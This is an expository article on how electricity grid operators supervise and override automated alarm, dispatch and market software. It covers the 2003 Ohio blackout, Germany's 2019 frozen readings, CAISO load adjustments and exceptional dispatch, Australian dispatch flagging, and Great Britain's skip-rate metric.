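Eighty-eight minutes after the last valid alarm, at 15:42, an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." They discussed a cold restart of the whole system, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already fragile and they would have lost the displays they still had. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line disconnected, and the blackout spread beyond Ohio.

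The delay made the remedy much more drastic. The investigators modelled cutting off 500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, and then another 500, and concluded that cuts of this kind would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before the line failed, operators would have had to cut 1,500 megawatts. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and had to send crews for the rest, so even an operator who understood everything at 15:42 might not have completed the cuts in the 23 minutes before the line failed.

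### Over-reliance and missing information

Until 14:32, FirstEnergy's operators mainly lacked information. Their displays still showed the correct position of every breaker, but the operators would have had to search many separate screens to find a change, and they had no reason to start looking.

AEP's first call gave FirstEnergy's operators a clue that their alarm software might not be working, because AEP's equipment had recorded an event on a shared line and FirstEnergy's had recorded nothing. Looking up the line would not have helped, since it was already back in service. By the second call, the first of the three lines had been out for 14 minutes, and the breaker displays could have shown it. The operators instead treated the absence of alarms as evidence against a report that AEP had confirmed on site. This was over-reliance on software they had some reason to doubt, since staff told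 the investigators that the alarm program had failed before.

MISO's failure had more mixed causes. Its operators received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers but had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. Poor display design was more to blame than misplaced trust. The wrong answer about Stuart–Atlanta is harder to excuse, because a single phone call eventually corrected it.

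NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". This seems right, provided the organisations bear most of the responsibility. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall from the others. Several people had separate clues but rarely shared them.

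### Frozen readings in Germany

The automation that failed in Ohio was only supposed to inform people. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes a case from January 2019 in which automatic generation control received bad data directly and acted on them for 44 hours.

At 13:25 on 9 January a telecommunication link failed between a substation in Austria and one in Germany. The link sent TenneT, one of Germany's transmission companies, readings from four cross-border lines. The lines were exporting 723 megawatts to Austria when it failed, and TenneT's controller kept using that figure as the current value. Over the next day German wind generation fell from 34 gigawatts to 4, and the real flow reversed until Germany was importing up to 330 megawatts. The controller therefore calculated a surplus that did not exist and reduced generation. This left a real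 shortage of up to about 1,000 megawatts, but the control room saw the system as balanced.

The frequency of the whole continental grid fell by an average of 0.03 hertz, too little to trigger the existing alarms, which started at 0.05. Amprion, the German company that coordinates the northern half of the area, noticed the drift at about 10:00 on 10 January.

Amprion and its Swiss counterpart then made a clever check. Each area's control error is its excess exports plus K times the frequency deviation, K being the −10B of NERC's formula. Across the continent, excess exports must add up to zero, because one area's export is another's import. Therefore

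Σ ACE = K_total × Δf.

With K_total at about 27,000 megawatts per hertz and a deviation of −0.03 hertz, the errors should have added up to about −810 megawatts, but the reported sum was positive. At least one controller had to be using wrong data, though the sum alone was not enough to tell which.

TenneT checked its controller's inputs at 17:00 and found nothing wrong. Each of the four readings matched its backup value, because the equipment had copied one frozen measurement into both places. At 23:00 TenneT rang all its neighbours to compare readings line by line. These matched too, because its staff read out correct values from other instruments instead of the numbers the controller was using. They did not compare the controller's inputs with the flows calculated elsewhere in their own system until the next morning. They corrected the error at 09:37 on 11 January.

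These engineers distrusted their system enough to check it twice, so it is hard to call their mistake over-reliance in the Ohio sense. They were misled because they assumed that two matching values came from two separate measurements, and because the phone check did not cover the faulty data.

The drift alone would have done little harm, but frequency also dips every evening when power stations change their schedules on the hour in large steps. At 21:02 on 10 January, one of these dips added to the drift, and frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006. France automatically disconnected about 1,700 megawatts of industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance. Nearly all of the continent's fastest reserves were in use, so another large failure would have forced further cuts.

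Eurelectric (2019), the European electricity industry's association, objected that ENTSO-E's main recommendation addressed the hourly dips, although the frozen readings were the actual cause. Eurelectric's members include generating companies, which would bear much of the cost of smoother schedules. By ENTSO-E's figures, the dip contributed more than the drift, which accounted for about 0.06 of the 0.192 hertz. But the grid withstands such dips every day, so Eurelectric's argument is stronger on the question of what the control rooms should have caught.

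### Market errors that looked normal

Errors in market software can last far longer, because they cause no disconnection or drop in frequency. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), a January presentation to market participants, disclosed five issues. Four involved wrong settings, data or code, and the fifth was a reminder about bidding rules.

The longest-lasting fault concerned market power. When a transmission limit leaves only a few suppliers able to serve an area, CAISO's software can replace their offers with lower ones based on estimated costs. From March 2021 to September 2025, the software wrongly marked some limits as uncompetitive in the last two intervals of each hour in the five-minute market. It may therefore have cut some plants' offers without good reason. CAISO considers the potential impact limited. A dispatcher reviewing those intervals would have seen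 a workable dispatch at a believable price, with no missing data and no alarm.

Another error affected three hours of the day-ahead market on 7 July 2025. CAISO had assigned a network limit to the wrong area, and companies trading power across its borders paid too much. Staff found the mistake after the deadline for correcting prices, so the charges stand.

Some errors were much easier to spot in principle. In autumn 2024 the software lost a fuel price index for two plants and inserted a reference offer of $2,000 for eleven days, which any check for implausible values should catch. CAISO reports that this and two similar mistakes did not affect dispatch or prices.

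In the remaining case, a battery's readings were wrongly counted as part of customers' demand in one area of CAISO's market. The real-time forecast follows recent demand, so it moved with the battery's readings. On CAISO's example day, the forecasts differed by about 10 percent of maximum load. Dispatchers routinely compare the forecast with actual demand, but the "actual" figure contained the same mistake, so the two numbers could agree and both be wrong, as with TenneT's backup values.

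CAISO found and published these errors itself, which is to its credit. The list naturally contains only the errors that somebody eventually found.

### Experiments on monitoring

People who supervise mostly reliable software may miss a fault even when it is visible. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of how this harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges.

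*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected this, lit a red lamp and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" lamp stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told all participants that the software was not fully reliable.

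For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults caught. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but in all eleven later blocks the people with alternating reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. Their detection rate rose above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the other group's rate stayed low. Both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges entirely by hand, so the gap did not come from a difference in ability.

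When the software's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether that reliability was high or low. Participants seemed to form an opinion of the software early and then monitor it less, even when it missed seven faults in every ten minutes.

For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off without telling anyone. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

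A person's attention can matter more than the software's quality. The alternating software caught 72 percent of faults on average. If a person caught 80 percent of the rest, the pair would catch about 94 percent. Someone working with the better constant software, which caught 87.5 percent, would have to notice 55 percent of its misses to do as well. If they noticed fewer, the more reliable software would lead to a worse overall result. Utilities still should not make their software erratic to keep operators attentive.

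In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the software's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for the main result. In the main experiment, participants had two other tasks and gave their attention to those.

The participants had little practice, and faults came every few minutes. A dispatcher may wait months for a serious fault, knows the grid far better than the participants knew their task, and has colleagues in the room. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to control rooms, but the general effect probably carries over. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that complacency could limit performance after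 a total software failure, even if the software had previously been 99 to 100 percent reliable.

FirstEnergy's control room partly resembled the main experiment. Nothing on the desk indicated a fault, the evidence was on other displays, and the operators were busy with other work, including calling power stations to ask for more voltage support. But callers also told the operators directly that something was wrong, and the experiments did not test how people respond to such warnings.

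### Alarms for the alarm system

Since 2018, NERC's standard TOP-010 has required North American grid companies to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm software fails, a function FirstEnergy lacked.

In 2003, a monitor that only checked whether the alarm program was running would have missed the failure, since the diagnostics at 15:08 found every process running while the alarms were frozen. A better monitor sends a harmless test event through the system every minute or so and raises an alarm if the event does not reach the operator's desk. It also has to run on separate equipment, since FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled program and failed in the same way. The rule's requirement to notify operators is just as important, because in 2003 the automatic pages went only to the computer staff.

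ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes measures to protect Europe's grid companies against faulty readings. Controllers should receive their main and backup readings from different sources by different routes. An alarm should sound if a cross-border reading does not change for, say, one minute. Software should compare each measurement with the state estimator's value and check that the flows at each border substation add up to zero. Companies were still installing some of these measures when ENTSO-E published the list.

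In 2019, an alarm for unchanged readings would have exposed the fault at TenneT within minutes. Comparing the reading with the state estimator's value would also have exposed it once the real flow moved away from 723 megawatts, because the estimator was using correct data from other instruments.

ENTSO-E also added a backstop based on clocks that count the grid's cycles. Fifty cycles make one second of grid time, so the clocks lose time when frequency is low. At 0.03 hertz below normal they lose

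(0.03 ÷ 50) × 4 × 3,600 ≈ 8.6 seconds

in four hours. The new alarm sounds if grid time shifts by more than 6 seconds in four hours. This would have been much slower in 2019. Grid time was 14 seconds behind on 9 January and 43 seconds behind at 10:00 the next morning, an average loss of only about 5.6 seconds every four hours. The drift grew as the wind dropped, so the alarm might have sounded during the night, but it might equally have come little sooner than Amprion's engineers did.

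Continental Europe had a poor first half of 2023 and missed its frequency target for the year because of frequent long drifts, according to ENTSO-E's *2023 Annual Load-Frequency Control Report* (2024). ENTSO-E had been convinced that its measures would make these drifts smaller and rarer. The target allows frequency to be more than 0.05 hertz from normal for up to 15,000 minutes a year, and the total had stayed between 9,000 and 11,000 from 2020 to 2022. Frequency in 2023 was mostly too high, and the control areas of Bulgaria and France contributed most. ENTSO-E does not attribute the drifts to frozen readings, so they are not evidence that the alarms for frozen readings failed. Long drifts can have other causes, and an alarm does not ensure that anyone corrects them.

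### Flagging suspect results in Australia

In Australia, software flags suspicious dispatch results and people investigate them. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main electricity markets, explains the process in *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021). Under the national rules, automated procedures flag intervals in which a "manifestly incorrect input" may have changed prices materially. AEMO must then determine whether there was such an input, and must also report on how well the flags work.

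The idea came from NEMMCO, AEMO's predecessor, which proposed it to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), the body that makes the market's rules. Under the proposal, software would test the results of each dispatch and publish any flag in real time. Staff would then have 30 minutes to establish that an input was wrong. They could question any value the dispatch software used except companies' bids and offers.

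A false flag temporarily leaves traders unsure whether a price will stand. NEMMCO therefore proposed that at most half of the flagged intervals should be false, which on 2004's results meant fewer than eight a year. This design target was based on a single year and does not show how many flags have proved real since.

At least one group did. On 17 June 2021 the procedure flagged the intervals ending between 12:15 and 13:00. AEMO's *Incorrect SCADA values at Dederang Terminal Station* (2021) records that wrong readings from a substation had affected dispatch, and that AEMO replaced the original prices. (SCADA is the system that collects measurements and sends commands to equipment.)

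AEMC's *Final Rule Determination* reports that in November 2008 NEMMCO asked for the removal of the requirement that most flags prove justified. The request does not necessarily mean that too many flags were false, because a majority standard becomes harder to meet as real errors become rarer. Suppose the software flags eight real errors and eight false ones in a year. If better instruments then reduce the real errors to two, only 20 percent of the flags will be justified, although the data have improved and the test is no worse. A fairer standard would count the errors the flags miss and the time staff spend on false ones, which in this example would be four hours a year if each false flag took half an hour.

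Flagging is a limited safeguard. The market runs six more five-minute dispatches during the 30 minutes allowed for review. AEMO can replace a price afterwards, but by then the power stations have already followed the instructions. The procedures also need updating as people discover new kinds of error. In July 2023 AEMO decided to extend them to the services that keep frequency steady (*Consultation on the amendment of automated procedures*, 2023).

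AEMO proposed almost the opposite for Western Australia, which has a separate market. *WEM Procedure Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023), a consultation draft, puts the automatic checks before dispatch. The software selects suitable data and looks for substitutes for any that are missing. If it cannot find a substitute for essential data, AEMO does not run the dispatch program for that interval. AEMO said it knew of no automatic check it could run in the 30 minutes after dispatch that it would not already have run.

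Checking inputs first is better for the grid, since it can stop a bad instruction before a power station follows it. But input checks only catch data that look wrong on their own. A reading well within its normal range can still produce a strange dispatch, which a test of the results might catch. Neither check would have helped much with California's market-power fault, because the input data could be good and the results were believable for four and a half years.

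## Overriding an automated power dispatch

An operator who thinks a dispatch is wrong can intervene at three points. Before the dispatch program runs, the operator can change the demand forecast or the limits on the transmission lines. After it has solved, the operator can reject the solution or, on some grids, choose another. The operator can also bypass the program and tell a particular power station what to do. Each intervention is stronger than the last. The program still finds the cheapest plants after a forecast change, but a direct instruction overrides it completely for the plant concerned.

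California is a good place to see this in practice because CAISO publishes its procedures and has an independent department, the market monitor, that reviews operators' adjustments. In CAISO's real-time market, an hour-ahead run fixes many of the imports for the coming hour, a 15-minute run starts and stops fast-starting plants, and a five-minute run sends the final instructions. The 15-minute and five-minute runs produce separate prices.

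### Changing the inputs

An operator makes a load adjustment, which CAISO calls imbalance conformance, by adding megawatts to the demand forecast or subtracting them. According to the CAISO monitor's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), operators use it to compensate for model inaccuracies and to create spare capacity that can ramp up quickly. For example, if solar farms are producing 300 megawatts less than forecast, the operator can add 300 megawatts of fictitious demand so that the software dispatches enough power to cover the shortage.

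Operators can also change a transmission limit. CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment* explains that real flows differ, often predictably, from the flows the software calculates. If a line can carry 500 megawatts and its meter regularly shows 20 megawatts more than the software's figure, the operator can enter a limit of 480. CAISO also changes limits to leave a safety margin on some lines and to allow for unreliable measurements.

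Changing a line's limit affects fewer plants than adjusting the load, but the effect on those plants can be large. In the three-plant example from the start, lowering the limit on B's line from 30 megawatts to 20 would move 10 megawatts from B at $35 to C at $90, adding $550 an hour to the cost.

### Rejecting a solution or choosing another

CAISO's operators began blocking whole five-minute results in 2011, because staff and traders worried that prices known to be wrong were still being published. A block stops both the dispatch instructions and the prices. Common causes are errors in measurements, import schedules or load forecasts. The software also blocks some results itself, for example if demand appears to halve from one interval to the next. Operators blocked about a third more intervals in 2025 than in 2024.

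Operators can also block a single instruction to start a plant, stop it or change its configuration. They blocked 12 percent more of these instructions in 2025 than the year before, and 63 percent of the blocks prevented a shutdown. Sometimes the software was wrong because its model leaves out some characteristics of certain plants, such as pumped-storage hydro. Operators are probably also cautious, because they may have to explain a power cut if a needed plant shuts down, whereas keeping an unneeded plant running wastes some money that isn't theirs.

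Blocking a shutdown even briefly can be expensive. Suppose a plant is due to stop at midnight and restart at 07:00, and must stay off for seven hours between runs. If the dispatcher blocks the shutdown for a few minutes while deciding, the plant no longer has enough time off before 07:00 and must run all night. CAISO calls this the terminal condition. Under its current procedure, the software treats such a shutdown as binding, and a dispatcher who wants to keep the plant on has to issue a direct instruction with a recorded reason.

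At PJM, the grid company for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., dispatchers routinely choose among solutions. The dispatch program solves each case at several levels of demand, and the dispatcher approves one solution, which supplies the instructions to plants and feeds the price calculation. If the dispatcher approves none, the plants continue to follow their earlier instructions. The solutions differ by what PJM calls load bias, so choosing the one with the highest demand is much like entering extra megawatts in California, but the PJM dispatcher can see what each level would do before choosing.

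### Exceptional dispatch

An exceptional dispatch is an instruction to a power station that does not come from the market software. Under CAISO's *Real-Time Exceptional Dispatch* (2025), the generation dispatcher enters these instructions, and the manager of grid operations makes the final decision on whether they are needed. When reliability is at stake, operators can act without a superior's approval, even to cut off customers.

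The procedure lists 20 permitted reasons, including emergencies, voltage support, testing, errors in the network model, and problems that the market software is too slow to fix. The list also covers a recently added duty for batteries. As a last resort before a very high peak, the dispatcher can order them to charge and then hold their charge, even if they would otherwise sell it earlier in the market.

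The dispatcher has to use the market where possible:

1. If a plant is causing the trouble by straying from its schedule, the dispatcher orders it to comply. This does not count as an exceptional dispatch.
2. If the need isn't immediate and a plant can start within an hour, the dispatcher waits to see whether the next market run selects it.
3. If the market won't solve the problem in time, the dispatcher turns first to plants already committed to providing capacity for reliability, and weighs their costs and how much each would help.
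4. If none of those is available, the dispatcher discusses using another plant with management, or simply uses it if there is no time.

The instruction sets a minimum, maximum or fixed output for a stated period. In an emergency, the dispatcher telephones and reads out a standard script, and the instruction counts as issued once the call is complete. Otherwise, the dispatcher can send it electronically with the plant's normal instructions. The dispatcher records each instruction in the market software with a code for its type, or in a separate log if that software is down. Anyone who later corrects an entry must also log the correction.

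Most exceptional dispatches deal with constraints that the market model does not contain. CAISO also gives reliability requirements as a reason and, occasionally, software limitations and failures. In January 2026, planned transmission outages accounted for 68.5 percent of the volume, unit testing for 15.9 percent and voltage support for 8.7 percent. Voltage is one of the missing constraints. The simple dispatch problem set out earlier includes prices, outputs and line limits but not reactive power, so it would never keep a plant running just to hold the voltage steady.

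In 2025, exceptional dispatches supplied only 0.41 percent of the energy used on CAISO's grid, or roughly 95 megawatts in an average hour. The share was 0.34 percent in 2024. Of the 2025 energy, 59 percent was the minimum output of plants that operators had started or kept on. Another 28 percent came from plants whose offers were below the market price, so they would probably have sold it anyway. The remaining 13 percent was priced above the market and is closest to the skips that Great Britain counts.

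The volume in that 13 percent more than doubled from 2024. The reason operators logged most often was testing, largely of new plants that were not yet making offers to the market, so the increase did not reflect a sudden loss of trust in the software.

CAISO's market monitor puts the extra cost of exceptional dispatch at $8.4 million in 2025, about 0.1 percent of wholesale power costs. Of this, $6.2 million went to plants whose market income did not cover their start-up and running costs, and $2.2 million paid for energy priced above the market.

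A plant owner who knows the operator needs the plant may charge too much for it. CAISO therefore limits the offers it will pay in some cases, such as when a transmission limit leaves little competition. Elsewhere in the West, grid companies in CAISO's real-time market pay only the market price for energy they order manually, so the owner gains nothing by asking for more.

### The evening pattern of load adjustments

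Load adjustments involve far more power. In 2025, between 18:00 and 19:00, when solar output fades and people come home, CAISO's operators added an average of about 1,400 megawatts to the forecast for the 15-minute run and about 430 megawatts for the five-minute run. The hour-ahead adjustments were also much larger than the five-minute ones.

The gap probably exists because later runs can change less. The hour-ahead run can buy imports and the 15-minute run can start a plant, but the five-minute run mostly adjusts the output of plants that are already on. An operator who wants extra capacity at 18:30 has to request it early, and can drop the request later if it is not needed.

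This practice dates from 2017, when adjustments in the earlier runs grew sharply. It is unusual in the West, where most other areas in the real-time market make their larger adjustments in the five-minute run. The monitor describes CAISO's 15-minute adjustments as an outlier in size and frequency.

The evening peak of 1,400 megawatts was about 400 below the peaks of 2023 and 2024. But the highest hourly average for morning adjustments rose to around 770 megawatts, from about 70 the year before.

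Operators made much larger adjustments on some days. Daytime adjustments of 2,500 megawatts or more occurred mainly on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low and plants deviated from their schedules. Most of the extreme evening adjustments occurred during a record heatwave in late May.

### A 1,500-megawatt adjustment, step by step

Suppose forecast demand for the next hour is 40,000 megawatts, and the day-ahead market has already bought exactly that much. Running plants can supply up to 40,300 megawatts at $50 or less per megawatt-hour. Importers offer another 900 megawatts at $70. An idle gas plant offers up to 400 megawatts at $90, but it costs $12,000 to start and can't run below 100 megawatts.

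The operator worries about the sunset and adds 1,500 megawatts in the earlier runs. Demand then turns out to be 40,000 megawatts after all, and the operator leaves the five-minute run unadjusted.

| | 15-minute run without adjustment | 15-minute run with 1,500 MW added | Five-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand to meet | 40,000 MW | 41,500 MW | 40,000 MW |
| Plants already running | 40,000 MW | 40,300 MW | 39,000 MW |
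| Extra imports | 0 | 900 MW | 900 MW |
| Gas plant | Off | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| Price per MWh | $50 | $90 | $45 |

The adjustment first affects commitment, when the software buys the imports and starts the gas plant. By the five-minute run, it can't undo either decision and has 1,000 megawatts more than it needs, so it turns down the plants that were already running, and the price falls to $45.

The payments follow from the two prices. In the 15-minute run CAISO buys 1,500 megawatts beyond the day-ahead schedules at $90. In the five-minute run it sells 1,500 back to the suppliers at $45. The loss is

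1,500 × ($90 − $45) = $67,500

for the hour. No customer used the extra power, so CAISO has to spread that loss across the market's users. The gas plant earns $18,000 after its sell-back, but starting and running cost it $21,000. If it earns nothing else that day, it also receives a top-up of $3,000, known as bid cost recovery.

Some of this money is only a transfer from customers to suppliers. The real waste is the cost of the imports and the gas plant, minus what the other plants saved by producing less:

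$63,000 + $9,000 + $12,000 − $47,500 = $36,500,

taking $47.50 as the average cost of the output that the running plants gave up.

Now suppose the operator was right to worry, and clouds remove 1,200 megawatts of solar power that the forecast had already subtracted from demand. Without the adjustment, the running plants would cover 300 megawatts of the loss and leave the grid 900 megawatts short. If power cuts cost customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour, an hour of this shortage costs them $9 million. The adjustment is then worth making if such a shortage would occur on more than about one evening in 250.

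This overstates the benefit of the adjustment, because a grid company doesn't cut off customers as soon as it runs short of power. CAISO was holding about 2,700 megawatts of operating reserve at its 2025 peak, and batteries can respond within seconds. But using reserves leaves less for the next failure, so some risk remains.

An adjustment could also create a false shortage. If the gas plant in the example could supply only 200 megawatts, supply would fall 100 megawatts short of the inflated demand, and the software could set a very high penalty price even though the real grid had power to spare. CAISO uses a limiter that can trim an adjustment in such cases. CAISO's *BPM for Market Operations* (2026) includes an attachment on how load adjustments work.

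### The dispute over routine adjustment

The dispute is about operators adding a thousand megawatts or more on an ordinary evening. Few people object to adjustments during a heatwave or a software failure.

One objection to the practice is its effect on prices. During the evening peak in 2025, California prices were higher in the 15-minute run than in the five-minute run, and CAISO's monitor attributes this partly to the adjustments. In the worked example, importers received $90 for power that was worth less than $50 that evening. A battery owner who saw the same price might also have sold charge that would have been more useful an hour later.

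Routine adjustments can also hide faults in the model. If operators add roughly the same amount every evening and there are no outages, nobody has a pressing reason to find out why the forecast or the software keeps falling short. A single adjustment may reflect missing solar output, a poor forecast and caution, and an analyst can't easily separate them afterwards.

Fixing the software can remove some manual work. CAISO's real-time market could fail to find a solution when a plant's limits contradicted each other, so staff had been excluding such plants from the market. Since 13 November 2025, the software has instead relaxed the conflicting limit just enough to dispatch the plant. By January, CAISO had counted six avoided disruptions in the five-minute run, along with fewer manual actions. A plant may now occasionally receive an instruction it can't follow exactly.

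Operators defend their overrides by arguing that the software plans for a single forecast and includes little protection against forecast error. CAISO has a flexible ramping product, which pays plants to keep room to raise or lower their output. In the 15-minute market, however, it covers only the next 15-minute run and its three corresponding five-minute runs, so it doesn't help a dispatcher at 17:00 who is worried about 19:00.

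Even over that short period, the product covered forecast errors less often in 2025 than its 97.5 percent target. The monitor also found that its statistical method had mostly picked up weak or inconsistent relationships. These shortcomings give operators a fair reason to make adjustments, although the monitor criticises the size of those adjustments in the same report.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, tries to correct prices while leaving its operators free to act. When it orders a plant to run for reliability, the extra supply would normally lower the market price and discourage other plants from being available. ERCOT therefore calculates the price again without that plant's forced output and, if the second price is higher, adds the difference to the market price. This removes some of the distortion, but customers still pay for a plant they may not have needed. The method also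 corrects prices that are too low, while California's 15-minute price was too high.

### What happened when California cut back

From late December 2025 to early March 2026, CAISO ran a pilot to address the root causes of real-time load adjustments. CAISO told market participants in April that the average adjustment in peak hours was 50 megawatts in January and February, down from 1,400 megawatts in the same months of 2025. Operators made hour-ahead adjustments 1.3 percent of the time in January and 0.5 percent in February.

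CAISO described the quarter as relatively quiet, despite a winter storm that raised gas prices, which suggests that the grid had not needed those 1,400 megawatts every evening. The power flows between areas planned in the 15-minute run came closer to those in the five-minute run. More capacity was also ready to ramp up in most five-minute intervals than a year earlier, although creating such capacity was one of the purposes of the adjustments.

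That is good evidence against routine adjustment in mild weather, but other conditions had also improved. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring update*, reports that hydropower output across the western market averaged about 5,210 megawatts more than in the first quarter of 2025. Batteries supplied about 2,380 megawatts more in the evening. These sources may have provided some of the additional ramping capacity. Prices fell by 35 percent, but mainly because gas was cheaper, so the drop can't be attributed to the pilot. The pilot also ended before a heatwave in mid-March, when operators adjusted the day-ahead forecast.

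July 2026 was a harder test of a different adjustment. After the day-ahead market closes, CAISO runs a check called residual unit commitment to make sure enough plants will be available the next day. Operators can also add megawatts to the forecast used in this check. On 1 May 2026, CAISO introduced a reserve product that pays for flexible capacity to cover errors in the day-ahead forecast. CAISO says it also documented when operators would still make adjustments, based on the forecast, the reserves already bought and other operational concerns.

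| Adjustments to the day-ahead check | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with an adjustment | 452 | 139 |
| Share of all hours | 61% | 19% |
| Average adjustment | 835 MW | 125 MW |

The hours come from CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) and the averages from Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026). Mild weather is a poor explanation this time, because July 2026 included a four-day regional heatwave and power cost more than in July 2025. But two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp joined the day-ahead market the same day the reserve product began. CAISO credits both changes, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

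The operators' argument is stronger here than it was in the winter. The day-ahead software had been leaving some uncertainty uncovered, and adjustments fell once the market started buying protection against it. Operators made none in May, but used them for 19 hours in June and 139 hours when it got hot.

The new reserve cost about $10.6 million in its first three months. In 2025, operators chose the most cautious setting for the day-ahead check, enough to cover 97.5 percent of likely forecast errors, on only 4 percent of days. On 52 percent of days they added nothing. CAISO's monitor takes this as a sign that demand for the new reserve may be set much too high in most hours. A fixed requirement makes customers pay for extra caution every day, even when an operator would see no need for it.

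Real-time adjustments are harder to judge because the winter pilot did not include a hot summer evening. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market EDAM Performance* (2026) records that TEA, a market participant, asked for further analysis of what drives these adjustments and how they affect the market. To make them easier to judge, operators would have to log how much of each adjustment replaces missing power and how much is a precaution.

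## Measuring whether operators' overrides were justified

CAISO's monitor can add up the megawatts that operators put into a forecast, but the total does not show how many of those megawatts the grid needed. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, publishes a skip rate that comes closer to measuring this. It compares what the control room bought in each five-minute period with the cheapest purchase it could have made.

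Control room engineers correct imbalances through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Owners of power stations, batteries and other plants submit offers to produce more and bids to produce less (or, for a battery, to charge), each at a price. The engineers choose which to accept, using recommendations from software. An older program called SORT produces recommendations for most units, one zone at a time. The newer Open Balancing Platform handles batteries and small units, and can send hundreds of instructions with one command.

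NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as passing over a cheaper alternative, whether a person or the software made the choice. An engineer can cause a skip by accepting the software's poor advice or prevent one by overriding it. The skip rate therefore measures departures from the merit order, only some of which are overrides.

### The calculation

A bid or offer is "in merit" if it is among the cheapest that would together have met the need. For each five minutes, and separately for bids and offers,

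skip rate = in-merit volume not accepted ÷ total energy volume accepted.

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides for market participants, gives an example in which the grid needs 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) and eleven units, numbered from cheapest to most expensive, each offer 1 MWh. The control room accepts units 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The cheapest five are units 1 to 5, so it skips units 3 and 4, which could have supplied 2 of the 5 MWh, or 40 percent.

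Now suppose unit 3 was providing frequency response, a service in which a plant adjusts its output automatically as frequency changes. Suppose the control room also accepted one of the two most expensive units only to position it for the same service. NESO removes both units from the calculation. That leaves 4 MWh to account for, and the cheapest four units are now 1, 2, 4 and 5. The control room skipped only unit 4, so the rate is 1 of 4, or 25 percent, even though its engineers took the same actions as before.

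NESO removes several other kinds of volume first, in stages. The volumes below are NESO's, and the percentages follow from them.

| Stage | What NESO removes | Accepted (GWh) | Skipped (GWh) | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22,600 | 14,500 | 64% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms | 22,600 | 12,200 | 54% |
| 2 | Plants that need very long notice, and units behind congested lines | 12,300 | 6,600 | 54% |
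| 3 | Actions that the control room tagged as solving a network problem | 8,900 | 4,300 | 48% |
| 4 | Volume that would mean reversing an earlier instruction | 8,900 | 4,200 | 47% |
| 5 | Plants with a notice period or minimum run of 31 minutes or more, and pumped storage changing between pumping and generating | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 6 | Units providing frequency response or moving into position for it | 3,800 | 1,400 | 37% |

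Each exclusion has a fair reason. A wind farm can't produce more just because the price is attractive, and an engineer who needs power in ten minutes can't use a plant that takes an hour to start. But the control room itself applies the tags at stage 3, so a poor choice with a network tag isn't counted. By stage 6, the calculation covers about a sixth of the volume the control room accepted.

A skip rate means little unless its stage and denominator are given. NESO's headline rate uses stage 5, but NESO also publishes a rate that divides the skipped volume by all actions, including those taken for network problems. With the figures above, this would lower the stage 5 rate from 40 percent to about 9 percent. For batteries alone, Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025) puts the volume skipped in January 2025 between 56 and 213 gigawatt-hours.

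### The record since January 2025

The headline skip rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. It averaged 39 percent over the year. NESO then set a target of 30 percent for the first half of 2026 and averaged 31 percent over that period.

NESO credits better tools for most of the improvement. The control room now has a display that shows skips almost as they happen and lists the units engineers should instruct next to avoid further skips. An additional engineer dispatches batteries around the clock.

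Skip rates have since risen, reversing some of the earlier improvement. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives combined skip rates of 30 percent in May, 35 percent in June and 39 percent in July. NESO links the rise to low or negative prices, changing conditions and the limits of particular technologies. In some cases, engineers may have committed slower plants early and saved batteries for later. When conditions changed, the batteries were no longer needed and counted as skipped.

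The rate and the volume skipped can also move in opposite directions, so accurate figures can support a claim that dispatch is getting better or that it is getting worse. Between June and July 2026, the skipped volume of offers fell from 101 to 85 gigawatt-hours, but the rate rose from 34 to 38 percent because the control room needed much less extra power. From July 2025 to July 2026, the combined rate fell by 2.4 percentage points while the volume skipped rose from 205 to 241 gigawatt-hours.

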